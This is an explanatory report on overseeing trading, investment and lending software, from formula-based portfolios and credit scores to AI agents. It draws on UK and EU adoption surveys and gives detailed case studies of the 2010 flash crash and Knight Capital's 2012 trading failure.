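# Oversight of AI systems that make investment and lending decisions

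## How machines choose trades and loans, and what overseeing them means

Banks, brokers, investment funds and lenders use software to make financial decisions that people once made one at a time. The software forecasts which shares will rise, splits large orders into pieces and sends them to an exchange, and estimates whether a loan applicant will repay. Overseeing such a system means testing it before use, approving or blocking what it does, watching it while it runs, and answering for the results. Ordinary computer programs were trading shares and scoring borrowers long before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), and much of what regulators know about losing control of a machine comes from programs without AI.

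### Three kinds of decision

A quantitative fund chooses its investments by formula. A model forecasts the return on each share, and a program called an optimiser balances expected return against risk to set the portfolio weights, the fraction of the fund's money that goes into each share. In the simplest case, when returns are uncorrelated, each share's weight is proportional to its forecast return divided by its variance (the square of its volatility). For example, the model might forecast that share A will return 6% more than cash, with a volatility of 30%, and that share B will return 3% more, with a volatility of 15%. The ratios are 0.06/0.09 = 0.67 and 0.03/0.0225 = 1.33, so a fund with $90 million would put $30 million into A and $60 million into B.

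Suppose a data error doubles the forecast for A to 12%. Both ratios are 1.33, and the optimiser moves $15 million from B into A. No alarm goes off, because each order looks ordinary. Real funds do the same calculation for thousands of shares, setting the weights as w = (1/λ)Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the list of forecasts, Σ is the table of variances and correlations, and λ measures how much the fund dislikes risk. When shares are highly correlated, small errors in μ can produce very large swings in the weights, which is one reason managers cap them.

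Once the fund has decided to buy 390,000 shares, somebody still has to buy them without driving up the price. An execution algorithm splits a large order into many small ones and decides when to send them. The regular trading day on American exchanges lasts 390 minutes, so the simplest schedule buys 1,000 shares a minute. Better schedules buy more when the market is busy. The aim is to limit market impact, the price move that the order itself causes. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, regards limiting market impact as the most promising use of AI in the life of a trade, according to The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*. ESMA also called market impact "notoriously hard to model", above all for securities that seldom trade.

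A lender decides whether to grant credit by comparing the applicant's estimated probability of default with a cut-off. Suppose an applicant wants $10,000 for a year at 12% interest, and the lender pays 4% to borrow the money. If the applicant repays, the lender collects $1,200 in interest, pays $400 and keeps $800. If the applicant defaults, suppose the lender recovers $4,000 of the principal and no interest, so it loses $6,000 plus the $400. With a default probability p, the expected profit is 800(1 − p) − 6,400p, which reaches zero at p = 800/7,200, or about 11.1%. A cautious lender sets the cut-off at 10%. The model estimates this applicant's default probability at 8%, so the lender approves the loan and expects to make $224 on it. The lender would refuse an applicant at 12%, because it would lose $64 on average.

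The loan also shows why bad scores are hard to catch. Suppose the true default rate for people like this applicant is 12%, not 8%. The lender can't detect the error from one loan, since 88 in 100 such borrowers repay anyway. In a batch of 100 loans, the lender expects 8 defaults and gets about 12, a gap that chance could easily produce. In a batch of 1,000, it gets about 120 instead of 80, which is unlikely to be chance, but by then the loans are a year old. Errors in the other direction are even harder to catch. If the model overrates the risk of good borrowers, the lender turns them away and has no repayment records that would show the mistake.

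### Rules, scores and agents

The overseer's job has changed with each of the three generations of software used for investment and lending decisions: fixed rules, machine-learning models that output a score, and AI agents that act.

A fixed rule is an instruction that somebody wrote down, such as refusing a loan to anyone who missed a payment in the past year, or buying 1,000 shares a minute until the order is complete. The person in charge can read the rule and work out in advance what it will do with any given input, but foreseeing every input is harder. The typical failures are coding mistakes and market conditions that nobody thought about.

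A machine-learning model learns the relation between inputs and outcomes from past records instead of following a rule that a person wrote. It outputs a score, such as a forecast return or a default probability. The person in charge picks the data, the outcome to predict and the cut-off, and then has to judge the result by testing it. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. It was the most common type of model in British finance in 2024, with 32% of the AI uses in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Transformers, the design behind language models, made up 10%.

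A person can follow one decision tree but not several hundred at once, so firms use explanation methods. In the same survey, 81% of the firms using AI had at least one such method, and 64% used Shapley values. This method takes the difference between one applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs, by averaging what each input adds across all combinations of the others. For the applicant at 12%, against an average of 6%, it might assign plus four points to a short credit history, plus three to high card balances and minus one to a steady income. A loan officer can then see which inputs moved the score, but only repayment data can show whether 12% is right. When the Bank of England asked firms how well they understood the AI they used, 46% answered "partially" and 34% "completely". Models bought from other companies accounted for much of the gap in understanding.

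An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, uses tools and takes actions, such as placing an order, without approval of each step. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) defines agents more loosely, as any language model with access to outside tools, for instance to run code, use the internet or perform trades. The person in charge now sets a goal and decides which accounts and tools the agent may use and how much money it may use. This is a bigger change than the step from rules to scores, because a wrong score does no harm until a person or system uses it, whereas an agent's mistake may already be an order in the market. An agent can also take different steps on different runs of the same request, so passing a test gives less assurance than it would for a formula. Agents also read text from outside, such as news or email, in which a stranger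 may have planted instructions.

Systems from different generations also work together. An agent may call a return model and pass the order to an execution algorithm, only for a fixed rule to block it because it exceeds a certain size. Newer technology does not always involve less human approval. A rule-based execution algorithm sends thousands of orders a day that nobody approves, while a bank may require an employee to approve every paragraph a language model drafts. Readers who forget this can easily misread surveys of "AI autonomy".

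### Where people can step in

People can exercise control over such a system before deployment, before each action, during operation, and afterwards.

Before deployment, the main tool is validation, which tests whether a model is soundly designed and performs as expected. Validation continues once the model is in use. For the credit model, a validator would take 1,000 old loans that were not used to train it and compare predicted with actual defaults. This test is limited because the loans reflect past economic conditions, which may differ from those the model will face. Validation works best alongside effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. American bank regulators have recommended both since 2011 as a defence against model risk, the chance of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly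 used.

Either a person or a machine can check each action before it happens. Human-in-the-loop means that a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market, for example because of its size, price or effect on total exposure. Which of these is practical depends mostly on how many decisions there are and how long each takes to review. A lender with 2,000 applications a day, at ten minutes each, needs about 42 people working eight-hour days, which is expensive but possible. A broker running 500 orders on the one-a-minute schedule above sends 500 small orders every minute, too many for any staff to read. Human approval can therefore cover loans and the fund's choice of weights, but execution has to rely on automatic checks and on whoever set their limits.

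In human-on-the-loop oversight, a person monitors the system while it operates by itself and can intervene, usually with a kill switch that immediately stops the system's trading and cancels its open orders. Exchanges have a cruder tool, the circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. Monitoring helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Overseers have months to respond to a drifting credit model, but may have only minutes to stop a faulty trading program.

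Audit, explanation and liability come after a decision is made. Auditors reconstruct what happened from logs. A US lender that turns an applicant down must send an adverse action notice stating its specific reasons. Courts and regulators can make the firm pay. Liability cannot reverse a trade, but it gives a firm a reason to spend money on testing and monitoring beforehand.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of market regulators, issued a supervisory toolkit on 25 May 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the toolkit is non-binding and covers the whole life of AI systems, from traditional machine learning to agents. The software vendor ipushpull describes the toolkit's four levels of human oversight and says IOSCO expects supervisors to determine which level a firm's system is at. Under human-in-control, a person decides everything.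 Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop have roughly the meanings given above. Under human-out-of-the-loop, according to ipushpull's *Where should AI operate in your process?*, the system "acts independently".

The levels are useful, but they describe only how oversight is designed. A reviewer who has ten seconds per application is formally in the loop, and so is one who has approved the last 4,000 recommendations without reading them. A supervisor would want to know how often reviewers make overrides (decisions to depart from what a model recommends or a control requires) and whether those overrides improve the results.

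A firm's controls cover only its own orders. Herding, where traders copy one another or act alike so that their orders push prices the same way, can happen even when every participant stays within its limits. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, examined what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. It warned that they could amplify volatility and shortages of liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

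Who does the supervising depends on the business. In the United States the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency are among the supervisors of banks, while the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees brokers and fund managers. Lenders also answer to consumer-protection agencies, whose concern is the applicant's treatment more than the bank's survival. Britain divides the work between the Prudential Regulation Authority, a part of the Bank of England that looks after the soundness of banks, and the FCA. In the EU, national authorities supervise algorithmic trading under a directive known as MiFID II, and ESMA tries to keep them consistent, most recently with the February 2026 guidance that Manta and Marinai, in *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, describe. Data-protection authorities have a say over automated credit decisions too. (American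 official texts since October 2026 may speak of "Super Intelligence", or SI, which is now the federal government's name for AI.)

### Who uses what

The best recent numbers come from the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which had the detailed questions about agents. Of the firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the samples differ.

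Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The same proportion, 80%, used agents for decision support. Some 46% had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement in real time. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

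The widely quoted 2% figure probably makes the sector look more cautious than it is. Nearly half the firms had agents that execute actions within predefined rules without waiting for a person each time, which is human-on-the-loop oversight at best. Decision support may involve no action at all, so many of the "agents" behind the 80% figure would not count under the stricter definition. Coding and office productivity were the most common purposes.

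The regulators' 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but it counted uses of AI rather than firms, so the two figures don't show a flat trend. The Bank of England reported that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, that 24% of those were semi-autonomous, with people brought in for critical or ambiguous decisions, and that 2% of uses were fully autonomous. The 2024 results also give some idea of where lending fits in. Retail banking accounted for 11% of uses. Along with general insurance and risk and compliance, it was one of the areas where firms most often rated a use as highly material, meaning that much depended on it.

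Controls have not kept up with policies. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the full 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported each of ongoing monitoring and periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years before. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about security. It is difficult to see how a bank can effectively challenge a model whose inner workings it has never examined. The same article cautions that the sample is small and that the firms reported on themselves.

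For investment firms, the main European source is a survey that ESMA and national regulators ran in the third quarter of 2025. It drew 728 responses, which listed 836 uses of AI, about half of them still in development. Most uses involved drafting, summarising, data processing or coding. Portfolio risk management came up 20 times, portfolio optimisation 19, algorithmic trading 10, high-frequency trading 3 and automated advice 2, together 6% of the list. ESMA classed 17% of all uses as agentic and 5% as "human out of the loop". Among agentic uses, 10% were out of the loop. That means only about 14 of the roughly 42 uses without a human in the loop were agents, and the rest were older kinds of AI.

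The sample is unusual, however. Portugal and Malta supplied 44% of the responses, while Luxembourg, Europe's biggest fund centre, supplied only five responses. A third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer. Among large firms, 96% used AI or planned to, while 65% of the smallest had no use for it. Europeans do use algorithms to place orders, but the survey probably has only ten algorithmic-trading entries because few respondents were trading firms and ordinary execution algorithms were not reported as AI.

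ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) also found that few funds appeared to have rebuilt their strategies around AI. Finadium's *ESMA examines AI reality vs. hype for EU investment funds* notes that this finding relies on the firms' own assessments and disclosures. A year earlier, Bagattini (2024), an ESMA analyst, put the share of managers who saw AI as a key part of the investment process at 14%. Dutch firms seem keener on AI. *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, found that 53% of 323 institutions used AI or intended to within a year, rising to as much as 75% among large managers and proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money). The proprietary traders used it to forecast prices and tune their strategies, which puts machine learning close to the trading decision.

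JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 relayed by 凤凰网. Firms of this sort have used trading algorithms for years, so the ban presumably covers only the newer systems. By contrast, the American broker Robinhood opened its accounts to retail customers' AI agents in 2026, a use of AI that surveys of institutions do not cover.

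### Are autonomous agents already mainstream?

The strongest claim for agents comes from Bryan Zhang, executive director of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), which published *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* in April 2026. He says in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* that four in five firms are deploying AI at some level and that agentic systems "have crossed into the mainstream". Traders disagree, at least about their own work. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 20 November 2026) reports that they expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

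The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the Cambridge survey, "mainstream" means that over half of firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had got past the pilot stage. The firm thinks most of that 21% are probably fintechs, younger technology-led companies, using specialised products with the regulatory rules and risk limits built in. Most uses of AI in the survey were back-office work such as software engineering and data management. The claim therefore holds if "agentic" means that a firm has agents in some part of its business, but the British figures strongly contradict it if the word means that agents choose investments or approve loans by themselves.

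The traders have an obvious interest in their forecast, and they give no date for "a long way off". The 9% ceiling in the British survey supports them for roughly the next twelve months, at firms that answered a regulator's questionnaire. Applying it much further ahead would be rash, because the Bank of England reports that agents are growing more sophisticated. The forecast also covers only agents that take over a trader's job. Execution algorithms have sent orders without anyone's approval for decades, and the best-documented failures of control in financial markets come from these older kinds of programs.

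## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, with no news to explain either move. The flash crash involved no AI and, as far as anyone has established, no malfunction. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, published a joint report that autumn. Few people dispute the report's timeline, but the argument over the crash's causes went on for years.

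### The afternoon, minute by minute

Shares had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the firm as Waddell & Reed. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The contracts were worth about $55,000 each, or $4.1 billion in total. The firm owned a lot of shares and sold the futures as protection, because a seller of futures gains when the market falls.

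The firm handed the order to an execution algorithm. According to the joint report, as quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash* (a different paper with the same main title), the algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Tying an order to volume is a common way to limit market impact. The sale took about twenty minutes. The joint report noted that the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using a mix of manual trading and algorithms.

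The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell all day and hold small positions for short periods. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought E-Minis and sold the equivalent shares in New York, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-Mini fell 3%. High-frequency traders, who had bought in the first minutes, sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their positions. They did much of their trading with one another, which the joint report called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

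At that moment Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard on the exchange, paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. It does this when a cascade of stop orders would move the E-Mini by more than six index points. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, so one sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none until it reopened the market with an auction. The price then steadied and began to rise. Aldrich and colleagues date the full recovery of the futures to 2:55.

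SEC chair Schapiro (2010) told the Senate that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m., leaving it 9.16% below the previous day's close. The circuit breaker for the whole stock market required a fall of 10%, so it was not triggered.

In some shares, buyers almost disappeared. Sell orders then executed against stub quotes, placeholder bids as low as one cent that dealers posted to satisfy a duty to quote and never expected to honour. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Dealers had also posted stub quotes to sell, and someone paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled those trades, using the 60% cut-off, which they chose after the event.

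### How trading back and forth sped up the sale

A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume responds the same way whether that volume comes from new buyers or from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Suppose the program's share is 9%, everyone else trades 20,000 E-Mini contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells goes straight to an investor who keeps it. Total volume then settles at about 22,000 contracts a minute, of which the program sells 1,978.

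If high-frequency traders pass each of those contracts along so that it changes hands five times within the minute, the program's next 1,978 contracts add 9,890 to the volume, which rises to 29,890. The next minute's target is 9% of that, or 2,690. The target for the minute after is 3,011, and sales eventually level off at 3,273 a minute. The program is then selling 65% faster, although no additional investors want the contracts.

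If other trading is B contracts a minute and each contract the program sells changes hands n times, total volume settles at V = B/(1 − 0.09n) contracts a minute.

| Times each contract changes hands | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,978 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 36,364 | 3,273 |
| 8 | 71,429 | 6,429 |

Above about 11, volume would never settle, and the program would sell faster every minute until it ran out of contracts. Traders in the real market do not recycle contracts at a fixed rate, but Kyle describes the same mechanism in the lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, and concludes that hot-potato volume sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

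The actual figures are similar. Duffy (2010), the head of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the Senate that about 1.6 million E-Minis changed hands between 2:00 and 3:00. That is roughly 26,700 a minute, 9% of which is 2,400. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or 2,700 a minute. It must have sold the other 40,000 in about seven minutes, or roughly 5,700 a minute. So it sold about twice as fast after the low as before it, and prices rose despite the faster selling.

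### Can one seller explain the crash?

The exchange, CME Group (2010), responded to the joint report by calling the sale a legitimate hedge, carried out in a normal way. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and the firm sold more than half of them while the market was rising. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, the firm accounted for less than 5% of sales. CME Group had an interest in the matter, since the joint report placed the start of the crash in its market. CME Group (2015) still maintained that futures had not caused the crash.

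The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, a 9% target would produce only 4.5% of current volume. More importantly, total volume includes contracts that high-frequency traders resold a second after buying them, so it is the wrong measure of how much selling was left for somebody to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The program's sales of 35,000 contracts could account for a gap of that size.

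The exchange's point about the rally is harder to answer because the program, which had no price limit, sold quickly during both the collapse and the recovery. Its selling therefore cannot explain the collapse by itself, and the supply of buyers must also have changed.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the exchange's records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. Among accounts that traded heavily but held small positions, they classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, or more than 6,000 together with slower market makers. Their buying and selling followed recent price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before, so they had not panicked or changed strategy. They had little room to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, and when they cut their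 positions just before trading paused, prices fell further.

The study concludes that high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but it does not show that their trading was harmless. It covers only completed trades, so it cannot show who withdrew buy orders or who posted orders without meaning to trade. It is also not an independent check on the joint report, because the report drew on an early version of the study and the researchers had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

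Another possible cause is a breakdown in arbitrage between markets, for which Menkveld and Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence in *The Flash Crash*. If arbitrage did break down, the fund manager was relying on buyers in Chicago alone when it most needed those in New York. In their article for INSEAD Knowledge, a business-school magazine, they add that the shares whose prices first diverged across trading venues were also the first to crash. A breakdown in arbitrage would help explain why an order that was small relative to the whole American market did so much damage, though it could also have been a symptom of the panic.

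### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from London through a one-person company. The American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC alleged that his spoofing had contributed to the conditions behind the flash crash (CFTC, 2015).

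The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes how Sarao had a standard trading program modified to place several large sell orders at least three price steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so that everyone could see them but almost nobody could fill them. On 6 May it ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. and replaced or changed the orders more than 19,000 times. By the end it was offering 3,600 contracts, worth about $200 million and almost equal to all the buy orders in the market.

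The timing weakens the case for blaming Sarao. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, although he continued spoofing by hand until 2:45, placing and cancelling other large orders. The CFTC also counted at least 442 days on which the program ran, and a flash crash occurred on only one of them.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the theory that Sarao caused the crash against the full record of E-Mini orders, timed to the millisecond, and judged it "highly unlikely". They found that a surplus of sell orders several steps from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. A large, badly executed sale in an already nervous market fitted the data better. They concede that some trading programs may have been monitoring such surpluses, and that nobody can now rule out a chain reaction. IHS Markit's *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo*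 compares Sarao to a looter during a blackout, which seems about right.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to CFTC (2016), Sarao also admitted manipulating the E-Mini price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. This was not an admission of causing the crash. The court ordered Sarao to pay about $38.6 million and imposed a lifetime market ban, and in January 2020 a judge added a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

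### Who could have stopped it

Every program followed its owner's instructions. The fund manager's algorithm sold at 9% of trading volume, the high-frequency programs kept their positions small, and Sarao's orders stayed too far from the market price to be filled. The fund manager had not set a price limit on its order, which would have been a sensible precaution. The other firms had no reason to think their own systems were failing, and none of them could halt another firm's. Only the exchange could stop everyone at once, and its pause is the only control known to have taken effect before the futures recovered.

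It is less certain whether the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that prices for the main S&P 500 fund were published with growing delays during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the data feed began to label those trades as late. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. The pause may have been needed for that to happen, or the delays may have been a by-product of heavy trading. The five-second pause was too short for a committee to decide anything, so it mainly helped firms whose computers could send new orders immediately.

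### Price bands, halts and later tests

The stock market had nothing like Stop Logic for individual shares. Regulators started a trial of single-share circuit breakers in June 2010 and a trial of new rules for cancelling trades in September, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The exchanges also banned stub quotes.

From April 2013, a system called limit up-limit down replaced the first trial with price bands. The bands are based on a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies they are set 5% above and below that average, so a share averaging $40 cannot trade below $38 or above $42. These bands would have prevented Accenture's shares from trading at a cent in the 2010 crash. If trading stays stuck at a band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes.

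The market-wide circuit breakers changed at the same time and now trip when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close, instead of when the Dow falls 10%, 20% or 30%. The first two normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day. The new rules set the cut-offs for cancelling trades in advance, so someone who buys during a crash has a better idea of whether the trade will stand.

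The price bands worked poorly on the morning of 24 August 2015. Shares opened sharply lower, and the exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share). Dealers price a fund from the shares inside it, which is difficult when many of those shares have not opened or are paused. One large S&P 500 fund fell by about a quarter while the index was down about 5%. The bands prevented one-cent trades, but the pauses also hindered the arbitrage that normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. The exchanges later changed how they reopen paused securities.

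In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide breakers stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, and it did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. An industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended. The halts did not stop the decline, and the index closed 12% down on 16 March, but a halt cannot be expected to reverse a fall that has a real cause.

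Investors who expect a trading halt may also rush to sell while they can, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market hit the first threshold within a quarter of an hour, reopened, and hit the second within about two minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that night. Prices might have plunged without it, but the two thresholds were so much closer together than the American ones that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly.

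On 3 June 2024, a fault in the data service that publishes the price bands led to trading pauses in dozens of shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, briefly traded at about $185 before the exchange cancelled the trades. Even when the bands work, they limit only the price of a trade, so a firm can still lose large sums on unintended orders at ordinary prices unless it checks its orders before sending them.

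## Knight Capital's 45 minutes in August 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent the stock market millions of unintended orders. Its staff took about 45 minutes to stop them, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program at fault contained no AI. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

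### Old code on one server

Knight sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split a customer's order, known as the parent order, into smaller child orders. Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg depended on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not retest Power Peg.

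Suppose a customer wants 500 shares and the software buys 100 at a time. The counter stops the software after five purchases, and without it the software would keep buying until somebody shut it down.

The fault did no harm for seven years because no order activated Power Peg. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code to take part. The programmers reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would activate the new code instead.

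Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Installing software in stages normally limits the damage from a fault, since only a few machines have the new version at first. Here it probably tested very little, because customers had no reason to send orders for the exchange's program before it opened.

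### The morning of 1 August

At 8:01 a.m., some customers' pre-market orders reached SMARS, and an internal system began sending staff automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The firm therefore had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before losing any money.

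After the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass that information to SMARS, which kept sending child orders.

Staff tried to find the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working and went back to the previous version, a standard response to a bad software update. The old version was safe only when no order carried the flag, and flagged orders were still coming in, so those seven servers began running Power Peg too.

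By the time Knight stopped the orders, its system had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It also had short positions of $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

Knight's trading also affected other investors, some of whom got better prices than they otherwise would have, while others got worse ones. In 75 of the stocks, Knight made up more than 20% of trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

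The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its shares fell by three-quarters in two days. Getco, a rival trading firm, helped rescue Knight and merged with it the following year, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013).

### What the market access rule required

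The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and it took effect in stages during 2011. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a private trading venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

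Under the rule, a broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and must have automatic controls designed to block orders that would exceed either. Both limits apply to the total across all orders. The broker must also screen out probable mistakes, which it can identify by the price or size of a single order, the amount ordered over a short period, or signs that an order duplicates an earlier one. The last two checks would have mattered most at Knight, because a trade of 100 shares does not look wrong by itself.

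A broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits. FINRA (2025), the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, criticises firms that let a trading venue set the limits for them. As a narrow exception, SEC staff let a broker hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker. The customer must be better placed to run them and must not be trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*.

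At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and the chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a violation, but also as an honest drafting error.

The weakness was in the reviews behind the chief executive's signature, and better wording in the certificate would not have stopped any orders. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Eight senior employees signed supporting statements for the chief executive, and all of them believed that Knight complied. The certificate made one person answerable, but it could not reveal a missing control because nobody had looked for one.

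### What Knight's controls covered

Knight did have controls, and several of them worked as designed.

| Control | What it covered | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for mistaken orders | Customers' orders before they reached SMARS | The fault arose inside SMARS, after the checks |
| Price cap of 9.5% from the best quote | The limit price of parent orders | It did not apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
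| Position limits | Some trading groups' completed trades | They left out orders still waiting in the market |
| Limit of $2 million on the "33 Account" | Trades that Knight could not match to a customer's order, among other things | Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic block |
| PMON, a monitoring screen | Positions after each trade | It relied on somebody noticing a problem |
| Automatic shutdown after losses | Certain strategies of one trading group | It did not cover SMARS |

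The 33 Account could have revealed the fault, because the unwanted shares accumulated there and senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening. But PMON gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know that the account had a $2 million limit. PMON also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong when staff needed them. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

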